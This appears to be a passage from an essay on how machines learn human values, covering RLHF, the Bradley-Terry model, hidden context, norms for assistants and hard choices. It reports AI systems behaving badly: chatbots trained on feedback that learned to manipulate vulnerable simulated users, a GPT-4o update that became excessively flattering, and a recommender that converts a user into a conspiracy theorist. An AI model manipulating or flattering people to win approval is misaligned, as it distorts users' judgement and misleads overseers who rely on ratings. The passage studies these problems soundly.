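The pointers problem also applies to perfectly rational people. A woman may care about the happiness of strangers she can never affect. A machine then couldn't infer from her choices how much she cares, even if it knew her planner exactly. If she holds this concern for its own sake, the machine couldn't derive it from her other ends either. It would have to ask her, and her answer might depend on how it worded the question.

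## Learning values that take shape when people are asked

If the construction view is right, asking people what they value partly determines their answers, so what a machine learns from those answers reflects the questions as well as the people.

Chatbot developers already train their systems on answers like these. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they work roughly as follows:

1. A chatbot writes two replies to the same prompt.
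2. A person, usually a paid rater, picks the better one.
3. Engineers train a second program, the *reward model*, to give replies scores that would explain the raters' picks.
4. They train the chatbot to write replies that score highly.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual formula for the third step is the Bradley-Terry model. If $u(a)$ and $u(b)$ are the scores of two replies, the model assumes that a rater picks $a$ with probability

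$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

Suppose that raters see the same two replies 100 times and pick the first 73 times. The scores that fit best satisfy

$$u(a) - u(b) = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters, so they could be 1 and 0 or 6 and 5. The gap would be zero if raters had split evenly, and about 2.9 if they had picked the first reply 95 times out of 100.

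The scores can depend heavily on how the engineers collect the answers. In the road safety experiment described earlier, support for the programme that saved more lives was 67% when people chose between programmes and 4% when they filled in a missing number. A reward model trained to fit the choices perfectly would score that programme about 0.7 higher than the other, while one trained to fit comparisons worked out from the numbers perfectly would score it about 3.2 lower.

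Fitting scores to a person's comparisons also produces an ordering where the person has none. Lena prefers the slightly better research post (A-plus) to the ordinary one (A) but has no preference between either of them and teaching (B). If she chose between each pair many times, picking A-plus over A 95% of the time and choosing at random in the other two pairs, the best-fitting scores would be about 0.66 for A-plus, 0 for B and −0.66 for A.

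| Pair | How often Lena picks the first | What the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus and A | 95% | 79% |
| A-plus and B | 50% | 66% |
| B and A | 50% | 66% |

The scores rank A-plus above teaching and teaching above A, but Lena has neither preference. Asking her another thousand times would give the same scores. An engineer who checked the predictions against her choices would notice the poor fit, but a machine trained only on the scores would confidently steer her away from A and towards teaching.

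Researchers who study the values of language models have the same dispute. For *Utility Engineering* (NeurIPS 2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or stopping an attempt to shut the model down, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They used 500 outcomes and asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the two outcomes half the time. Utilities fitted to some of GPT-4o's choices predicted its other choices with 92.0% accuracy, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Among the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have coherent value systems. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell object in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that small changes in how researchers present a survey can greatly change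 the preferences a model expresses. The random program's result shows that forced choices alone don't produce a good fit, so GPT-4o's answers do have some order. But a model's answers can be very consistent in one format and different in another, just as a person's can.

### When the reason for an answer is missing

A reward model learns how often people prefer one reply to another, but not how much the difference matters to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families pay for their studies.

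Say that 80% of users are well off and find the information a small nuisance, worth −1 to them. It is worth 10 to the other 20%. (These values are only for illustration.) On average, the information is worth

$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2,$$

which is a good reason to include it. But a reply that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons, so its score is about 1.4 lower than the score of a reply that doesn't. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

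Siththaranjan and colleagues call a student's income *hidden context* because it affects the answers but isn't given to the reward model. They prove that, when there is hidden context, the fitted scores rank options by *Borda count*, an old voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. Lena's choices give A-plus an average of 72.5%, teaching 50% and A 27.5%, which explains the order of their fitted scores. If she had compared only A and teaching, they would have tied. Teaching moved ahead because A kept losing to A-plus, although those comparisons didn't involve teaching.

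Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover each option's average value from comparisons alone, however many there are. And raters who understand the system may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do in some elections.

The Pell Grant students could all have had settled views about what they wanted to read. On the construction view, though, even one person's preferences can change with context. If a rater prefers a cautious reply after reading about an accident and a frank one after reading about censorship, what they read beforehand is hidden context too. Engineers might know who every rater is and still average over what each had just read.

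To reduce the problem, Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that give each reply a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested them on a public set of comparisons in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The data given to the models didn't include which criterion each rater had used. For *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25.1% of the prompts. One of the new models did so on 13.4% when replies were compared by the bottom of their ranges. It picked the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts slightly less often than the standard model (66.2% against 68.2%).

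The improvement came from the caution, since the same model scored the harmful reply higher for 32.1% of the prompts when it used the average of each range. An engineer can still use a wide range as a sign that something is missing. But it doesn't show whether raters disagree with one another, would each answer differently on another day, or understood the instructions differently.

### When the machine can change the answer

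A machine may also influence how people evaluate what it does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who uses a recommender system that can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first one is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one is then worth 100. If the system shows him conspiracy theories at each of $T$ steps and counts his evaluation at the time, the total is

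$$-100 + 100(T-1) = 100(T-2).$$

This is above zero whenever there are more than two steps, so a system that maximises the total will convert him, even if nobody programmed it to spread conspiracy theories.

The engineers could tell the system to use Bob's evaluations from some other time, but that has its own problems:

| Whose evaluation counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him if there are more than two steps |
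| Bob's at the end | Converts him even if there is only one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one and pulls him back if he changes his mind |
| Every Bob he could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as being left alone | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each either risks influencing people in ways they wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system may do nothing. They suggest that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished replies resembles using Bob's evaluation at the end, because a chatbot can raise its rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

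Later work supports this concern. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, but a milder problem arose with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

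In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in a thousand, but users rated conversations higher when the risk was greater. The study measured the risk of distortion and couldn't confirm that anyone's values had changed. Still, it suggests that a user's approval is poor evidence that a chatbot has left their judgement intact.

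Bob already had an opinion, but if people form many of their opinions only when asked, a chatbot that asks millions of people could influence what they come to think without changing any view they already held.

### Learning feelings or ways of choosing

Because of these problems, several researchers have looked for something other than a list of ends for a machine to learn. Ana, the teacher whose ill father has become frail, asks an assistant whether he should move into a care home. The move seems cruel to her when she pictures him among strangers, but right when she pictures him falling on the stairs.

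*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) defines values as concepts that carry positive or negative feelings because of past rewards. The feelings depend on context. A familiar street can become frightening at night, for example, and Sotala thinks a machine should learn both the daytime and the nighttime reaction. The machine would first learn what a person finds rewarding, including food, comfort, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to predict how the person would rank different outcomes.

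For Ana this is better than a single score, because it doesn't treat either reaction as an error. It could also help a machine apply old values to new situations. American law once gave landowners all the space above their land, which would have let them forbid aeroplanes from crossing it. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine that had learned only that people favoured unlimited ownership would have decided for the landowners. If it had learned why they cared about their land, it could have inferred that a plane flying high overhead did them little harm.

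Sotala keeps the distinction between ends and means. On his account, some concepts stay appealing after the original reward is gone, while others lose their appeal. This is close to Allport's functional autonomy, and an experimenter could test for it by removing the reward. Sotala admits, however, that the theory doesn't yet make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their better judgement.

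It also doesn't settle what Ana should do. Sotala would have the machine predict how she would resolve the conflict if she thought it over, but he notes that the order in which she considers dilemmas might change the result. He suggests that the machine could then nudge her towards whichever values would be easiest to satisfy, if she approved of this by her present values. Bob's case shows that this safeguard is weak, because Ana's approval may depend on how the machine describes the nudge.

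Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people what they pay attention to when they choose. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion expresses a value. Their procedure builds what they call a *moral graph*:

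1. They start with a question that somebody might ask a chatbot, such as how to handle misbehaving children.
2. A chatbot interviews each participant about what a good reply should pay attention to.
3. It turns the participant's answers into a "values card". For a question about abortion, one card was about helping the person make their own choice without imposing any other agenda.
4. Participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation.
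5. These judgements become links in the graph, each pointing from one value to a wiser one.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Most participants (89.1%) felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. The values of people with relevant experience often ranked highest, including those of women who had sought advice about abortion, although nobody had labelled them experts.

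That last result is encouraging, because a system that counted every opinion equally could easily have obscured what those women had learned. The approval ratings are harder to interpret. Participants also said they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. Perhaps the interview uncovered something they already cared about, or perhaps they worked out an answer with the chatbot and liked it. Researchers could test this by having two different chatbots interview each person a month apart and checking whether the cards were similar.

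A moral graph might give Ana's assistant better questions to ask, such as what makes an ordinary day good for her father. It may also rank his dignity above her convenience, but it can't rank his company against his safety unless participants have agreed about cases like hers. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the graph, so they haven't shown that doing so would improve its advice. Their definition also relies on people being able to say what matters to them beyond its usefulness. Someone who makes that distinction only when an interviewer asks could make up a criterion as easily as they could make up an end.

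### Norms for assistants

Another approach is to align an AI system with norms suited to its role instead of with the user's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a utility function leaves those reasons out. They would still use reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values against one another. But they think a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant, and that the people affected by a system should negotiate its norms.

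This gives a clear answer about Bob, because a good recommender doesn't turn its users into conspiracy theorists to make them easier to please, even if they are satisfied afterwards. Ana's assistant could likewise follow norms of telling her what it knows about falls and care homes and of not exploiting her guilt. People could tell that it had broken the second norm without knowing how much she values her father's company.

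But people have to agree on the norms, and their answers about norms may depend on wording as much as their answers about care homes do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour agreement over adding up preferences. This should help a little, because people who negotiate have to give reasons and hear objections. Even so, Ana's assistant needs some idea of her ends to choose which facts to mention.

Developers have begun to write down norms of this kind. In an early method called constitutional AI, a language model compares replies using a short list of principles. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such principles are vague and give no order of priority for when they conflict. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is much longer and mainly describes a way of judging. It generally relies on good values and judgement rather than strict rules, though it includes a few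 absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, relies more on rules. It ranks instructions by who gives them, and distinguishes rules that users can't override from defaults that they can change. Both documents also state some broad ends, such as being helpful and avoiding serious harm.

Both documents describe how the company wants its assistant to behave, not what users value, so they are closer to role norms than to a model of anyone's ends. Unlike in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal, the company has the final say over the norms.

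### Leaving some choices open

Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be on a par, has proposed designing machines to recognise such cases. Her workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values* (2025) makes three suggestions. Machines should work with information about values themselves instead of stand-ins for them. Engineers should build a separate, small algorithm for each group of situations in which the same things matter. A person should decide when a choice is genuinely hard.

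Amazon wanted its recruitment program to find the best candidates, but the program used resemblance to successful past employees as a stand-in. Most of those employees were men, so the program marked down applications that mentioned, for instance, a women's chess club.

The third suggestion suits the construction view best. If Ana has no settled preference about the care home, watching her won't reveal one. An assistant could show her that safety favours the move and company counts against it, and then leave the decision to her. When she answers, she is making a commitment, and the assistant shouldn't treat her answer as a measurement of a preference she already had. Chang thinks people's values develop partly through such decisions.

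The machine would first have to identify a hard choice. In Lena's case it could check whether the better option changes across the weights she finds reasonable, but it would need those weights to do so. How it describes the options could also push Ana toward one of them before she decides. The first suggestion is also difficult in practice, because an engineer who wants a machine to work with fairness itself still has to give it some data, and whatever data the engineer chooses may be another stand-in for fairness.

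Turchin doubts that AI safety should depend on human values, and suggests looking at methods such as confining a machine, limiting its capabilities or using full models of human brains. Confinement and limits don't require a theory of what Ana wants, and they would protect her from some large mistakes. But a confined machine could still give her bad advice about her father. A full model of her brain would presumably reproduce her conflicting reactions, so somebody would still have to choose which question to ask it.

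Turchin also proposes relying on commands and momentary wants, which are easier to identify than values. This works for a command like "book a visit to the care home on Tuesday", but less well when Ana asks for advice, because she wants help deciding what to want.

### What would count as a mistake

A critic may say that these complaints about distortion make no sense on the construction view. If Ana had no settled opinion before the machine asked her, the machine can't have got her opinion wrong, and whatever answer it draws out is as good as any other.

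But a machine's description of Ana can still be false. If it reports that she wants her father to stay at home, when she would have said the opposite in reply to an equally fair question, the report is false because her answer depends on the question. The reward model's ranking of A-plus above teaching was wrong about Lena in the same way. Ana also had some values before anyone asked, such as her love for her father, and a machine that gave his welfare no weight would be wrong about those.

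A machine that avoids these mistakes still has to decide what to do, and the most useful standard for that comes from the last row of the table about Bob. Carroll and colleagues call a way of acting, $\pi$, *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where each $\theta$ is a way in which the person could come to evaluate things, $EU_\theta$ is the expected total by that evaluation, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ means doing nothing. A machine fails the standard if even one of these evaluations rates its behaviour as worse than doing nothing.

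If $\theta$ ranges over the weights Lena finds reasonable, a machine may swap her ordinary research post for the better one, since that is an improvement at every weight. It may swap the post for teaching only if she decides it should. For Ana, it could suggest a handrail on the stairs, which makes sense whether she ends up worrying more about loneliness or about falls, but it should let her decide whether to move.

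The standard has a serious weakness. If someone could brainwash Ana into hating handrails, that version of her would have a veto, and the machine could hardly ever act. It seems better to count only evaluations she could reach without deception or pressure, but then somebody has to judge what counts as pressure, a judgment Carroll and colleagues had hoped to avoid. Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline, since Ana's father may fall while the machine waits for her to decide.

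Even so, the standard gives the right result for Bob. Converting him is worse than leaving him alone, judged by the evaluation he started with, and we can say so without assuming that he had a complete list of ends.
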